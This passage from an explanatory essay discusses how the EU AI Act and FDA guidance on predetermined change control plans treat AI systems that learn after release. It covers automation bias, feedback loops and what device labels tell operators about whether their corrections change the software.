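A clear statement in the instructions might still not reach the operator, because the provider addresses the instructions to the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. They must also tell workers that a high-risk system is in use at their workplace, but this does not explain what the system learns. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers for addressing automation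 bias as asymmetric.

### Systems that continue to learn

The AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release, which the European Commission's *Recital 128* explains as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. A major change to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, but the Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to these learning systems if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The Commission's page still shows the wording of Article 43 from before the 2026 amendments, so providers should check the amended regulation before relying on this exemption.

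*Article 15*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. Operators' beliefs could contribute to such a loop. Suppose radiologists check their software less because they think it learns from them, and the software trains on the results they accept. They will accept more wrong results, and the software will learn from those as if they were right.

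It isn't clear whether a system that saves notes counts as one that continues to learn. A coding agent with persistent memory adapts how it works even though its weights stay fixed, but Recital 128 doesn't mention notes or memory. The Act doesn't treat ordinary software development as a high-risk use, so the question doesn't matter for most coding agents, and these rules wouldn't help the developer with the debug files.

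### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The FDA can also authorise changes to a device in advance, a power Congress gave it in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application.

The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that the manufacturer describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer should also specify whether the changes will happen automatically and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between sites. A radiologist would need to know this to work out whether corrections made at their site could have any effect there.

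The guidance also recommends that manufacturers state in a device's labelling that it has such a plan and that updates may change its performance. This should help correct the belief that a device never changes, but it could encourage the belief that the device learns during use. A radiologist who reads that the software may change might assume that clicking "disagree" changes it, when the plan may only allow the manufacturer to retrain it once a year.

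Two sentences on the label could prevent this: "Your corrections do not change this software. The manufacturer may release tested updates." None of the EU or FDA provisions described here expressly requires a statement like the first one. Before buying the product, a deployer can ask the provider where corrections go, whom they affect and how long they last, and then put the answers next to the button operators use to correct the system.
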